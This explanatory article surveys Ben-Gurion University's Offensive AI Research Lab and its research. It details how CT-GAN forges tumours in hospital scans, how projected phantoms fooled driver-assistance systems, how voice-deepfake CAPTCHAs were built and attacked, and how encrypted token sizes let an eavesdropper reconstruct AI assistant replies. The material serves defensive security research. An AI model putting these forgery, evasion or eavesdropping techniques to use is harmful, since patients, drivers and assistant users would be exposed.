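# The Offensive AI Research Lab at Ben-Gurion University

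## How the lab began: forged medical scans and phantom road objects, 2018 to 2020

The Offensive AI Research Lab at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Be'er Sheva, Israel, studies offensive AI, the use or abuse of artificial intelligence for a malicious task, and develops defences against it. Yisroel Mirsky has headed the lab since it started in 2020. Criminals can use AI to gather information on a target, clone a voice or search for software flaws faster than a person could. They can also attack AI systems by exploiting knowledge of how a model works, for instance to evade a detector or plant a hidden fault in a product. Researchers usually call this second kind of attack adversarial machine learning.

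Mirsky worked on cyber defence before turning to offensive AI. His 2018 doctorate at Ben-Gurion University, which the university lists as *Online Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Securing the Internet of Things*, dealt with software that learns normal behaviour and flags departures from it. He then spent two years as a postdoctoral fellow at the Georgia Institute of Technology with the security researcher Wenke Lee, and returned to Ben-Gurion as a lecturer with money from the Zuckerman STEM Leadership Program to recruit students. A seminar notice, Ben-Gurion University's *Offensive AI* (2025), describes him as a tenured senior lecturer and winner of a European Research Council grant.

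The Offensive AI Research Lab's publication list includes the two projects that first drew attention to this work, though neither is strictly a product of the lab. Mirsky and three colleagues in Be'er Sheva published the research on forged medical scans in 2019, before the lab existed. Ben Nassi, another Ben-Gurion researcher, led the research on phantom road objects, which appeared in 2020, while Mirsky was affiliated with both Ben-Gurion and Georgia Tech.

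A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple arithmetic units, and training adjusts the connections between the units until the output fits a large set of examples. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks that compete. The generator makes fakes, the discriminator tries to tell them from real data, and training continues until the fakes look real. A deepfake is believable fake media (an image, video, voice or scan) made by a deep neural network, which is one with many layers. An adversarial example is a real input altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misjudges it.

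### Forging a CT scan

A CT scanner takes X-ray images of the body and assembles them into a 3D picture. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) asked whether malware could add a tumour to this picture, or remove one, before a radiologist saw it. They considered several kinds of attacker. Someone could add a small brain haemorrhage to his own scan to make an insurance claim. An extortionist could alter a few scans and demand money from the hospital to reveal which ones. A hostile state could add signs of cancer to a political candidate's scan, and even without surgery, weeks of follow-up scans might be enough to end the candidate's campaign.

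Hospitals keep scans on a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), a network whose central server receives scans from the machines, stores them and sends them to radiologists' screens. An attacker who controls that server, or the cable between it and the scanners, can alter every scan, while one who controls a single radiologist's computer can alter only the scans that radiologist opens. A quick search found 842 PACS servers exposed to the internet. Mirsky and colleagues list other ways to reach servers that are not exposed: phishing e-mails to the department's administrative assistant, weak Wi-Fi, insiders, and a visitor posing as a service technician.

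The researchers tested whether they could get in and install a device at a working hospital, with its permission. They waited at night until the cleaning staff opened the doors, then connected a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a credit card, between a CT scanner's workstation and the archive network, and hid it under a floor panel. The installation took 30 seconds. They could then control the device by Wi-Fi from the waiting room, about 20 metres away. To avoid touching patients' records, they scanned a medical dummy. The hospital's system sent the scan across the network twice, once unencrypted to a web viewer and once to the archive over TLS, a protocol that normally encrypts traffic, but the second copy was readable too. Within ten minutes, the device had also picked up the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members. Mirsky told HSToday, a US security news outlet,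 that hospitals leave scans unencrypted because the internal network usually has no connection to the internet, but that is no longer true in many places.

Forging a scan is harder than obtaining one, because a full lung scan can contain over 157 million voxels (3D pixels), far more than a GAN of 2019 could handle. CT-GAN therefore works on a small block. To inject a tumour, the software picks a spot near the middle of one lung or looks for an existing tiny nodule. To remove one, it finds the largest nodule. It cuts out the surrounding block, rescales it to a cube of 32 voxels a side, raises the contrast, and shifts all values into the range from −1 to 1. Then it blanks out a smaller cube, 16 voxels a side, at the centre. The generator fills the hole using the surrounding tissue as context, so the forged tumour can attach to a lung wall or an airway as a real one would.

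The generator's training data determines what it puts in the hole in the scan. Mirsky and colleagues trained two GANs on 888 scans from a public lung-cancer dataset. They trained the GAN that injects nodules only on those between 10 and 16 mm across, which are large enough to suggest cancer. There were 169 of these, which the team flipped, shifted and rotated to produce 11,323 training samples. They trained the GAN that removes nodules only on harmless ones under 3 mm. Each GAN took 26 hours to train on a single graphics card.

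The software then reverses the rescaling and contrast steps, which leaves the block slightly blurred. To hide the blur it adds random noise, matched to the noise in that patient's own scan, and blends the new block into the old one voxel by voxel. The final value is W·x + (1 − W)·y, where x is the generated value, y the original, and

W = G / (1 + e^(−(x + 500)/70)).

The values are in Hounsfield units, a density scale on which air lies near −1000 and water at 0. The fraction multiplying G is close to 1 for dense tissue, where the forgery shows, and close to 0 for air, where the original stays. G shrinks with distance from the centre of the block, so no seam appears at the edge. The software then pastes the block back and repeats the process. For an injection it does this up to four times, because the statistical risk of cancer peaks at four large nodules. For a removal it continues until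 no nodule over 3 mm remains. The procedure needs no manual retouching, so it can run as malware inside a network with no internet connection.

### Can radiologists tell?

Mirsky and colleagues recruited three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, and gave each of them 80 complete lung scans without mentioning any tampering. Thirty had a fake cancer added, thirty had a real cancer removed, and twenty were authentic. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of their 90 readings of scans with a fake cancer, and missed the cancer in 81 of 90 readings of scans where it had been removed. They judged that a third of the cases with fake cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. They made one mistake between them on the authentic scans, so poor skill does not explain their errors on the altered scans.

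For the second trial, the team told the same radiologists about the attack and asked them to find the fakes among 20 new scans. In the paper's introduction, the warning cuts the attack's success rate from 99% to 60% for added tumours and from 94% to 87% for removed ones, but in the results section the falls are from 99.2% to 70% and from 95.8% to 90%. The trial included only five patients with tumours added to their scans and five with tumours removed, so a couple of readings account for the difference, and neither set of figures is precise. Both sets show that the warning helped the radiologists detect added tumours but hardly helped them detect removed ones. It also led them to call real findings fake.

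The forged scans also fooled a screening program, the model that won the 2017 Data Science Bowl, a million-dollar contest in lung-cancer diagnosis. It accepted all 30 injected cancers. According to the paper's text, the model was fooled every time, but the accompanying table shows that it still found cancer in 4 of the 30 scans from which the team had removed it. The team also tried a cruder method, using software to paste ready-made tumours into healthy scans without a GAN. One of the radiologists identified all ten of these fakes, because the pasted tissue cut across airways and its noise did not match.

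The CT-GAN test had only three readers, and its generator dates from 2019. Readers also do badly in newer studies that use more images and general-purpose image models. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and Google's gemini-3-pro-image-preview make 1,280 chest X-rays showing disease, mixed them with 320 real ones, and asked four radiologists to identify the fakes. The radiologists caught 45% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 7.6% of the real images. They caught 56.1% of the fakes made from a written description alone, but only 34.0% of those made from a description and a real, normal X-ray. The second method is closer to CT-GAN, which also keeps most of a real patient's anatomy.

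A March 2026 study in the journal *Radiology* tested whether radiologists notice synthetic X-rays without being warned. According to Particle.news' *Deepfake X-Rays Can Fool Radiologists and AI, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, 17 radiologists looked at 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic, and only 41% suspected anything before the researchers told them that some were fake. Afterwards their accuracy averaged about 75%, and individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%. Healthcare in Europe reported that years of experience made no difference, though specialists in bones and joints did better. *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction* includes a smaller MRI test in which two neuroradiologists did little better than guessing, recognising 19.3% of synthetic images and wrongly rejecting 16.7% of real ones.

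These studies test two-dimensional images generated entirely by a model, so they do not repeat the CT-GAN trial. But they weaken any hope that radiologists would learn to spot fakes as they became familiar with them. In the Radiological Society of North America's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*, Tordjman, the *Radiology* study's lead author, called synthetic CT and MRI scans the logical next step, though CT-GAN had altered parts of real scans seven years earlier.

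### Signatures, encryption and a detector

If people cannot see the forgery, hospitals can still prevent it or use software to detect it. Existing technology is enough for prevention. Mirsky and colleagues recommend encrypting the traffic inside the hospital and having the scanner digitally sign every scan, so that any later change breaks the signature. The standard file format for medical images can already store signatures. The team had never seen a hospital archive use them, and a supplier with more than 2,000 installations told them that its customers did not switch on encryption because it was "not common practice". Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, wrote in *Maliciously Tampering with Medical Imagery* (2019), on his blog Schneier on Security, that he did not think device makers had considered data integrity at all. The RSNA page of 2026 again recommends watermarks and cryptographic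 signatures at the moment of capture, so the advice had evidently still not been widely followed.

A signature cannot reveal tampering in a scan that was never signed, so the lab built a detector for such scans. Standard forgery detectors look for disturbances in the noise that a camera sensor leaves on a photograph, but a CT scanner computes its images from many X-ray views and leaves a different kind of noise. In *Back-in-Time Diffusion*, Grabovski, Yasur and colleagues (2025) instead used diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to remove noise. Training adds random noise to real pictures in many steps and teaches a network to estimate what was added. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

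The detector gives the model a suspect scan in place of the noise and runs a single backward step. Because the model was trained only on real scans, that step tends to remove the faint traces of another generator while leaving genuine tissue nearly unchanged. The software then computes the average squared difference between the scan before and after, and a large difference suggests a fake. The method needs no forged scans for training, which matters because no examples exist yet from future forgery tools. It is a form of anomaly detection, the subject of Mirsky's thesis.

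Grabovski and colleagues measure success by AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. They report that their detector averaged 0.9 for injected tumours, against 0.79 for the best earlier method of the same kind, and 0.96 against 0.91 for removed ones. The results by dataset in the preprint, *Back-in-Time Diffusion* (2024), show that every method failed on tumours that CT-GAN had removed from CT scans, with the new detector scoring 0.55. The 0.96 average cannot include that dataset, since even perfect scores on the other two would bring the average to only 0.85. The likely cause of the failure, according to the preprint, is the noise that CT-GAN adds to hide its edits.

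The lab's detector works well on forgeries from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, and fairly well on tumours that CT-GAN adds (0.81), but it is ineffective against the removal attack of 2019. It is also hard to use on removals in practice, because someone must first choose which small patch of the scan to examine, and after a removal nothing draws attention to the spot.

### Phantom objects on the road

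The phantom attacks need no generator. An advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS) uses cameras and other sensors to warn the driver, brake or steer. Its object detector is a neural network trained on labelled pictures of real pedestrians, cars and signs. A picture of a pedestrian has the same outline and colours as a pedestrian, and the training data contained no projections labelled as fake, so the network has not learned to tell the two apart. *MobilBye* (2019), a forerunner of the main study, used a projector to feed traffic signs to a system from Mobileye, a large ADAS maker, and showed that a drone could carry the projector.

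In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) extended this to a Tesla Model X and to images that appear too briefly for most drivers to notice. They tested two generations of Tesla's Autopilot hardware, HW 2.5 and HW 3, and the Mobileye 630. In the team's own account of the first experiments, reproduced by Paganini (2020), a human figure projected onto the road made the Tesla brake from 18 to 14 miles per hour, and projected lane markings led it across the yellow line into the oncoming lane. The Mobileye device, which only informs the driver, announced false speed limits from projected signs.

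For the later experiments, the team hid the phantom in an advertisement. In *Attacking Tesla Model X's Autopilot Using Compromised Advertisement* (2021), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues inserted a stop sign into the upper left corner of a McDonald's commercial from YouTube for half a second. They played the commercial on a 42-inch television placed beside the Tesla's route on a closed campus road, and the car stopped in the middle of the road. The 2020 abstract mentions images lasting "a few milliseconds", but the reliable durations were longer. They were 0.42 seconds for the Tesla and an eighth of a second for the Mobileye, according to Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*, a repost of a WIRED article.

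The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which should have detected nothing. Nassi and colleagues found that the car relied on the camera when the sensors disagreed. They suspect a "better safe than sorry" policy, which is defensible because, as Nassi told WIRED, a system that dismissed unconfirmed objects would probably have some accidents.

The team wrote to Mobileye and Tesla between May and October 2019, and neither company accepted that it had a vulnerability. By the researchers' account in Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*, Mobileye answered that there was "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw, and nothing of interest" because the system had seen an image of a street sign and read it. Tesla declined to comment because the researchers had switched on an experimental stop-sign feature. The researchers replied that this had no bearing on the braking or the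 lane change, and left the stop-sign test out of that first paper. In 2020 Tesla added that Autopilot is for attentive drivers with their hands on the wheel, and Mirsky replied that people do not use it that way.

Charlie Miller, then in charge of vehicle security at the self-driving company Cruise, raised a more technical objection. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, would register a billboard as a flat board whatever it displayed, so he thought the attack would fail against most fully autonomous cars. The researchers had not tested any car with lidar. Miller's objection limits the finding to systems that rely on cameras, which in 2020 included the driver assistance available to buyers.

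The team proposed adding GhostBusters to those systems to check each detected sign using the camera image alone. It has four small neural networks that each process different evidence. The first assesses whether a sign belongs in the surroundings, with the sign itself blanked out. The second processes the sign's surface, where bricks or leaves may show through a projection. The third processes brightness, since a projected sign gives off more light than a painted one. The fourth processes the apparent motion between frames, from which it can infer depth. A fifth network combines their internal results to classify the sign as real or fake.

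In testing, the committee recognised 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting any real signs, while one ordinary network trained on the same task reached 97.6%. Splitting the evidence also means that an attacker who fools one network still has to fool the others. However, all the footage came from night drives in a city, with phantoms on nine surfaces. The system was also trained to check only road signs, so it doesn't cover the pedestrian that made the Tesla brake.

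Later papers have adapted the idea. In *bAdvertisement* (2022), Nassi and other Ben-Gurion researchers hid phantom signs in printed advertisements. An attacker could insert them without visiting the road, by breaking into the computers that prepare the print file. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) includes an attack that projects false lane lines onto a test track. It distinguishes this from adversarial examples because the model works as its designers intended, but the scene is false. *Ghost Attack* (2026) applies the method to face recognition, using an image that floats in free space. The Tesla and Mobileye results apply to hardware from 2020 or earlier. Software and sensors have both changed since, so a 2026 production car might respond differently to a stop sign shown for half a second. In early 2020, the researchers knew of no phantom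 attack outside a test.

### The case for building attacks

Mirsky and colleagues published the CT-GAN code, the tampered scans and a video of the hospital break-in online, "for reproducibility and further investigation". Releasing a working forgery tool could also help forgers. The lab's general answer is that defenders have to anticipate an adversary's next move or they will always be reacting to the last one. It describes its objective as finding and mitigating threats before they become mainstream.

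The scan work gives that answer some support. The lab used CT-GAN to make some of the realistic forgeries it needed to test its detector, Back-in-Time Diffusion, and those tests showed that the detector fails on removals. The Zuckerman program reports that several health organisations and the US Food and Drug Administration turned to Mirsky's publications for guidance. The phantom work gives the answer less support. The team privately warned Tesla and Mobileye months before going public in January 2020, but early warning is of little use if a manufacturer doesn't think anything needs fixing.

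## Mapping the threat and testing callers, 2020 to 2023

CT-GAN and the phantom road signs each demonstrated a single attack. Mirsky also co-wrote two broader surveys, one on deepfakes and one on how attackers can use AI against organisations. Both warned that attackers use AI to impersonate people. In 2023 the lab published a defence, a test for callers who might be using a cloned voice.

### How deepfakes work

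*The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (Mirsky and Lee, 2020), published in *ACM Computing Surveys*, reviewed a field that had grown from three papers in 2017 to more than 250 in 2018–20. Lee had been Mirsky's host at Georgia Tech, so the survey was not the lab's work alone.

Mirsky and Lee sort deepfakes of people into four classes. In reenactment, one person's movements control another's image, so an attacker can speak and make the victim appear to say the words. The attacker may control only the mouth or gaze, or the whole body. Replacement puts one person's face into footage of another, as in a face swap. Editing changes an attribute such as age, weight or clothing, and synthesis creates a person who does not exist. Mirsky and Lee concentrate their survey on reenactment and replacement, which give an attacker control over someone's identity. They also mention forged medical scans like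 CT-GAN's as a sign that deepfakes had spread beyond faces.

Most face deepfakes are made in similar steps. The software finds and crops the face in a frame, then reduces it to a simpler description, such as the positions of the eyes and mouth or a 3D model of the head. A network generates a new face, guided by a driving signal such as another person's expression. The software then blends the new face into the original frame.

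The network behind the first well-known face swaps shows how the generating step can work. A Reddit user called "deepfakes", who was posting pornographic videos with celebrities' faces in late 2017, published it, and many later tools build on it. It has one encoder, En, which compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers, and two decoders, De, one for each person, which turn such numbers back into a face. Training teaches the network to reproduce pictures of both people, s and t:

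De_s(En(x_s)) ≈ x_s and De_t(En(x_t)) ≈ x_t.

Because the two people share an encoder, its numbers come to describe what their faces have in common, such as pose and expression, while each decoder learns one person's looks. To make a swap, the software encodes a picture of t and uses the decoder for s:

x_g = De_s(En(x_t)).

The result has the face of s and the expression of t. This design needs thousands of pictures of both people. By 2020 other models could work from a single picture of someone who wasn't in their training data, but they had to generate whatever the picture didn't show, and their output had more visible mistakes.

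Many detectors look for a particular mistake. Some examine single frames for a seam around the face, lighting that doesn't match the background, or traces left by the generator. Others examine changes over time for unfamiliar mannerisms, a missing pulse under the skin, flicker, or lips that don't close on the sounds B, P and M. Other detectors use a neural network to find the clues, training it either on labelled real and fake examples or, as in the lab's later scan detector, on real ones only.

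Mirsky and Lee doubted that either approach would last. An attacker who knows which flaw a detector looks for needs to fix only that flaw, for instance by adding a second discriminator to the GAN that checks for a realistic pulse. Filters and compression can remove a generator's traces, and small adversarial changes can fool a classifier. On three sets of test videos released in late 2019, the detectors' AUC was 0.86, 0.76 and 0.66. Even a detector that wrongly flagged only one real image in a thousand would raise a thousand false alarms per million. Mirsky and Lee therefore recommended methods that do not depend on inspecting the content, such as a verifiable record of where a video came from.

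Newer generators have made much of the survey's technical detail outdated. It covers GANs, encoder-decoders and recurrent networks, but not diffusion models. It gives little space to synthesis because Mirsky and Lee saw no clear attack goal in making new faces, yet the fake X-rays that fooled radiologists in 2026 were synthetic images. Its list of weak points (turned heads, hair, teeth, shadows, hands touching the face) describes the models of 2020 and is no longer a reliable way to spot fakes. Looking for seams is also less effective because, as Mirsky and Lee noted, a model that generates the whole frame leaves none. Their account of the contest between makers and detectors is less dated.

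### Ranking the threats to organisations

The second survey had eleven authors, from Ben-Gurion, four other universities, Microsoft and the Italian security company Pluribus One. In *The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations*, Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues (2023) give three reasons an attacker would use AI. The first is coverage, because automation lets a small team attack more organisations. The second is speed, which also gives defenders less time to notice the attacker inside a network. The third is success, for instance through a more convincing phishing call or a better choice of victim.

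Five academic teams reviewed 225 papers, guided by ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods from the US non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK divides an attack into 14 steps, from reconnaissance to the final damage. The teams identified 32 capabilities and sorted them into seven groups.

| Group | One thing AI could do for an attacker |
|---|---|
| Automation | Choose the next machine to attack inside a network |
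| Campaign resilience | Disguise malware so that analysts cannot see its purpose |
| Credential theft | Work out what someone typed from the sound of the keys |
| Exploit development | Find flaws in source code or finished programs |
| Information gathering | Copy a company's AI model by studying its answers |
| Social engineering | Imitate a colleague's voice or writing style |
| Stealth | Make outgoing stolen data look like normal traffic |

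To rank the capabilities, Mirsky and colleagues surveyed 35 people with at least two years' experience in both AI and security: 16 from academia and 19 from industry, a group that also covered government. Each scored every capability from 1 to 7 on four aspects. Profit (P) is what the attacker gains by using AI over other methods, and achievability (A) is how easily the attacker could do so. Defeatability (D) is how easily a defender could detect or prevent the attack, and harm (H) is the damage. The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and calculated a threat score:

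T = H × ½(P + A) / D.

The average of P and A represents the attacker's motivation. A score above 1 counts as a significant threat. For example, a capability with P = 0.8, A = 0.6, D = 0.35 and H = 0.6 has a threat score of 0.6 × 0.7 / 0.35 = 1.2. If the panel had rated the defences slightly weaker, at D = 0.25, the score would be 1.68. The ranking is therefore sensitive to opinions about defences, especially when the defences are poor.

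Nineteen of the 32 capabilities scored above 1. Impersonation ranked first, followed by spear phishing (deceptive messages or calls tailored to one victim). The paper's text puts the theft of AI models third, but its ranking chart puts mass phishing campaigns there. The chart is more plausible, since model theft ranked only tenth among the academics and was not in industry's top ten. The scored list omits record tampering, which the literature review had included, so the panel never ranked forged scans.

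Academics and industry both ranked impersonation first, but their other top choices mostly differed. Academics put biometric spoofing (fooling face or fingerprint recognition) second and the selection of vulnerable employees third. Industry's next choices were spear phishing, phishing campaigns and fake online personas, followed by finding software flaws and reverse engineering. Biometric spoofing did not make industry's top ten, perhaps because few organisations rely on biometrics. Academics were also more worried overall, with an average score above 1 for all seven groups. Industry's average was below 1 for stealth, credential theft and campaign resilience.

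The panel of 35 people was small for such fine distinctions, and it was not random. It included people from Microsoft, Pluribus One and four of the authors' universities. All of them received an explanation of how offensive AI threatens organisations before they answered. The form had 204 questions and took 30 to 60 minutes, or roughly 9 to 18 seconds a question. Impersonation's first place in both groups is fairly reliable, but a difference of one or two places lower in the ranking means little.

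Schröer, Apruzzese and colleagues (2024) later drew on a wider range of people and material in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), combining 95 research papers and 38 briefings from the security industry with the views of experts and laypeople. They applied one set of criteria to all their sources and also considered harm to individuals, which a survey about organisations largely leaves out. Their study is a better basis for describing how people use or might use AI offensively, but it does not rerun the panel's threat score, so it cannot confirm the order of the 32 capabilities. It is also not wholly separate from Ben-Gurion's circle, because one of its 16 authors is Ben Nassi, who led the phantom research.

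### Two findings four years later

The panel's view that social engineering was the leading threat is hard to test with the incidents reported in late 2026. India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, warned of AI-assisted attackers who abuse trusted business workflows to trigger unauthorised payments, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). That is close to social engineering, though an attacker can abuse a workflow without deceiving anyone. Other prominent cases involved breaking into servers. These incidents are too few to settle a ranking, but they suggest that it is risky for an organisation to prepare mainly for cloned voices.

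The other finding has not held up. Mirsky and colleagues wrote that AI was "not mature enough" for agents that attack without human supervision and aid. They concluded that it mainly helped with the first steps of an attack, and did not expect that bots would soon be able to navigate an organisation's varied systems on their own.

In November 2026 Google's threat intelligence group described what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack. The hackers used a system the group calls exploit_agent, according to Otto (2026) in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. In August, a TechRadar opinion piece, *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, had already described an intrusion into a major AI infrastructure platform with no human involvement from start to finish. Either both describe the same attack or Google has a stricter definition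 of "fully automated".

Other attacks mixed human and machine work. Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks involving AI agents in November, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure. The security company TrendAI linked CyberStrikeAI, an attack tool that uses 44 AI agents, to operations against Japanese targets, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). Microsoft linked the same tool to a break-in at an internet provider. The intruders reached subscriber records and planted web shells, small programs that accept an intruder's commands, on three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised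 Three Peer Servers in 13 Minutes* (2026).

The survey's timing helps explain the mistake. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025), which revisits the survey, dates the survey's first version to July 2021. The final manuscript is dated 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to predict text. Mirsky and colleagues had assumed that an attacker would train a separate model for each task, away from the victim's network and with little information about it. An LLM agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, needs no new training for each network. It can use the result of one command to choose the next.

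They were right about one consequence of automation, that some attackers would give up on secrecy and overwhelm defenders with fast, numerous attempts. Google's analysts found that the automated tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces.

### Testing a caller

The panel ranked impersonation first partly because victims have little defence against it during a phone call. Criminals had already stolen money this way. In 2019 someone using a cloned voice persuaded a chief executive to transfer $243,000, and a bank theft discovered in 2021 cost $35 million. In *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023), Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues proposed testing the caller. All four authors were at Ben-Gurion, and the paper appeared at the ASIA CCS security conference.

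In a live call of this kind, the attacker speaks normally. Software cuts the speech into pieces lasting from a hundredth of a second to one second, keeps the words and accent, and makes the voice sound like someone the victim knows. Some models need 20 to 30 minutes of that person's speech, while others need only a few seconds. Yasur and colleagues call a system real-time if it adds no more than one second of delay.

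Ordinary detectors passively check audio for flaws. As voice models improve, they produce fewer flaws, so detectors that depend on them become obsolete. Detectors can instead look for faint statistical traces, but noise and compression can erase these, and phone calls add both without any effort by the attacker. Detectors also do poorly on voice models and recording conditions that were not in their training data.

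Yasur and colleagues instead use a challenge-response test, in which the caller must do something that a real-time deepfake does badly. The test is named after the CAPTCHA tests that websites use to keep out automated programs. Website visitors usually have to interpret something, such as distorted letters, whereas the caller has to hum a tune, sing, cough, change speed, or clap while talking. A voice model trained on calm speech has not learned to make these sounds, and an attacker is unlikely to have recordings of the impersonated person humming.

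In one example, a user sends a call from an unknown number to the system. The caller first states his name, which the system records. It then plays an instruction: "at the tone, knock three times while introducing yourself." After the tone, it records the reply and checks four properties:

- **Time.** The reply must begin within about a second, so the attacker cannot switch to slower, better software.
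- **Realism.** A deepfake detector looks for distortion in the reply.
- **Task.** A classifier checks for the requested sound, since an attacker might otherwise stay silent to avoid distortion.
- **Identity.** A voice-recognition model compares the reply with the recording of the name, in case the attacker switched off the voice changer during the test.

If the reply passes all four checks, the user hears the recorded name and decides whether to accept the call. Otherwise the system hangs up and shows the user which one failed.

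Knocking is a convenient example but a weak challenge, because an attacker can pick up the knocks with a second microphone and add them to the fake speech. Yasur and colleagues rate the task as ineffective against advanced attackers. They rate singing and humming more highly, because the caller has to perform these tasks with the voice itself.

First they tested how well people could recognise cloned voices. Forty-one volunteers rated 90 short clips, 60 of them fake. The volunteers knew that some clips were fake. The best of five voice models, StarGANv2-VC, still fooled them 46% of the time, judged by comparing each volunteer's rating of a fake with their usual ratings of real voices. A victim under pressure who did not expect a fake would probably do worse.

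For the main test, 20 other volunteers recorded ordinary speech and replies to nine kinds of challenge, and the researchers used StarGANv2-VC to make fake versions. They set each of the three machine-learning checks to wrongly reject 1% of real replies, then ran 3,317 real and 8,758 fake replies through the whole system. The system caught 89% to 100% of the fakes, depending on the challenge, with an overall accuracy of 91% to 100%. The best passive detector, tested on ordinary fake speech at the same false positive rate, caught 66% and had an accuracy of 71%.

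This improvement seems to depend on combining the checks, and probably does not come from the challenges alone. The best realism detector's AUC rose from 0.949 on ordinary speech to 0.978 when callers talked and clapped, but fell to 0.833 when they coughed. Another detector did worse on every challenge. The whole-system test used only one voice model, from 2021, and the researchers did not test the time limit.

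They also tried the idea on video, using Avatarify, a public tool that animates a single photograph. It ran at 35 frames a second, with hardly any distortion while the face looked straight ahead. This was an improvement on the blurry real-time video described in the 2020 survey. The image broke down when the person performed some of the suggested challenges, which include turning around and pressing on the face.

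### An attack on the test

Yasur and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial examples might fool their checks, but thought this would be hard in a live call. Nguyen-Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), working in Dublin and Vietnam, tried such an attack in *D-CAPTCHA++*. The lab had not released its system, so they rebuilt the detectors and task classifiers from the published description.

They used a black-box attack, in which the attacker can query a model but cannot see its inner workings. They trained a surrogate model to stand in for the real detector, using the detector's answers to 51,270 queries. They then used the surrogate to find small changes that made fake audio pass as real, and hid these changes under louder sounds so that a listener would not hear them. A person still had to understand the challenge and choose a suitable prepared reply. They produced the voice with kNN-VC, a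 2023 model that could convert a clip within the one-second limit, though about a quarter of the words in its output were transcribed incorrectly in a test.

Almost every altered clip fooled the surrogate. When the clips were replies to challenges, the attack succeeded about 32% of the time against the other detectors and about 31% against the task classifiers. Nguyen-Le and colleagues then retrained both kinds of model on adversarial examples, and the rates fell to 2.3% and 0.6%. They call the hardened version D-CAPTCHA++.

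The attack is a serious warning, but it has not been shown to work on a live call. Nguyen-Le and colleagues did not test it against the identity check or over a phone line, where compression might remove the hidden changes. An attacker would also struggle to make 51,270 queries to a system that hangs up after a failed test. Nguyen-Le and colleagues do point out a gap in the identity check that an attacker could exploit without an adversarial example. The check compares the caller's voice before and during the challenge but does not establish whose voice it is, so an attacker who uses the same cloned voice throughout can pass.

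These results do not show that the test would work against the voice models of 2026, because the newest model in either study dates from 2023. The lab's case for challenges rests on an argument from an earlier proposal, *DF-Captcha* (2022), that inventing a new challenge is easier than developing a deepfake that can meet it. This holds as long as each new sound requires new work from the attacker, but a model trained on singing, laughter and background noise as well as speech could meet many challenges at once, including some that nobody had yet devised. Yasur and colleagues expected attackers to continue to lack suitable recordings of their targets for some time, but did not guarantee that later systems would have the same limits as those they tested.

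## Attacks on machine-learning models and AI assistants, 2023 to 2025

From 2023 the lab also studied attacks on AI systems themselves. The best known of these doesn't require any access to the AI. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) showed that someone who can only watch encrypted internet traffic can often work out what an AI assistant is telling its user. The subtitle calls this "remote keylogging", but the attack recovers the assistant's replies, not what the user types. An eavesdropper can sometimes guess the user's question from the reply, because assistants often repeat it.

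### Why encrypted replies leak

An LLM writes its reply one token at a time. A token is usually a word or part of one, normally including the space before the word. Because LLMs are slow, assistants send each token as soon as the model produces it, so the user can start reading. Encryption hides the characters in each message but not the message's size. The sizes are therefore a side channel, meaning information that leaks from how a system behaves.

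The OpenAI and Microsoft services that Weiss and colleagues tested sent the whole reply so far with each new token, plus a fixed amount of other data. For the reply "I have an itchy rash", the five tokens are 1, 5, 3, 6 and 5 characters long, counting leading spaces. If the other data took up 100 bytes, the five messages would be 101, 106, 109, 115 and 120 bytes long. The first message exceeds the fixed data by 1 byte, and the differences between successive messages are 5, 3, 6 and 5 bytes, which match the token lengths.

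The eavesdropper could be on the victim's Wi-Fi network, at an internet provider, or anywhere else on the route between the victim and the assistant. He doesn't have to break the encryption or send the victim anything.

### From lengths to sentences

Lengths alone leave too many possibilities. For example, the blanks in "She has a ____ and a ____" might be a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun. English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, so there are at least 880 × 905 = 796,400 grammatical sentences (the paper misprints this as 795,600). The replies in the team's data averaged more than twelve sentences.

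Nobody would write most of those combinations, and a language model is good at estimating which ones are likely. Weiss and colleagues took T5, an existing model suited to translation, and trained it to translate lists of token lengths into English as if they were a foreign language.

The model narrows the options for the next sentence by using the one it has just recovered as context. If that sentence was about how to apply itch cream, the next may be about how often to use it. The model also learns the assistant's usual wording, including stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", which began many assistants' replies at the time. Anyone could collect example replies from public datasets or by opening an account. Cryptographers call the equivalent method a known-plaintext attack.

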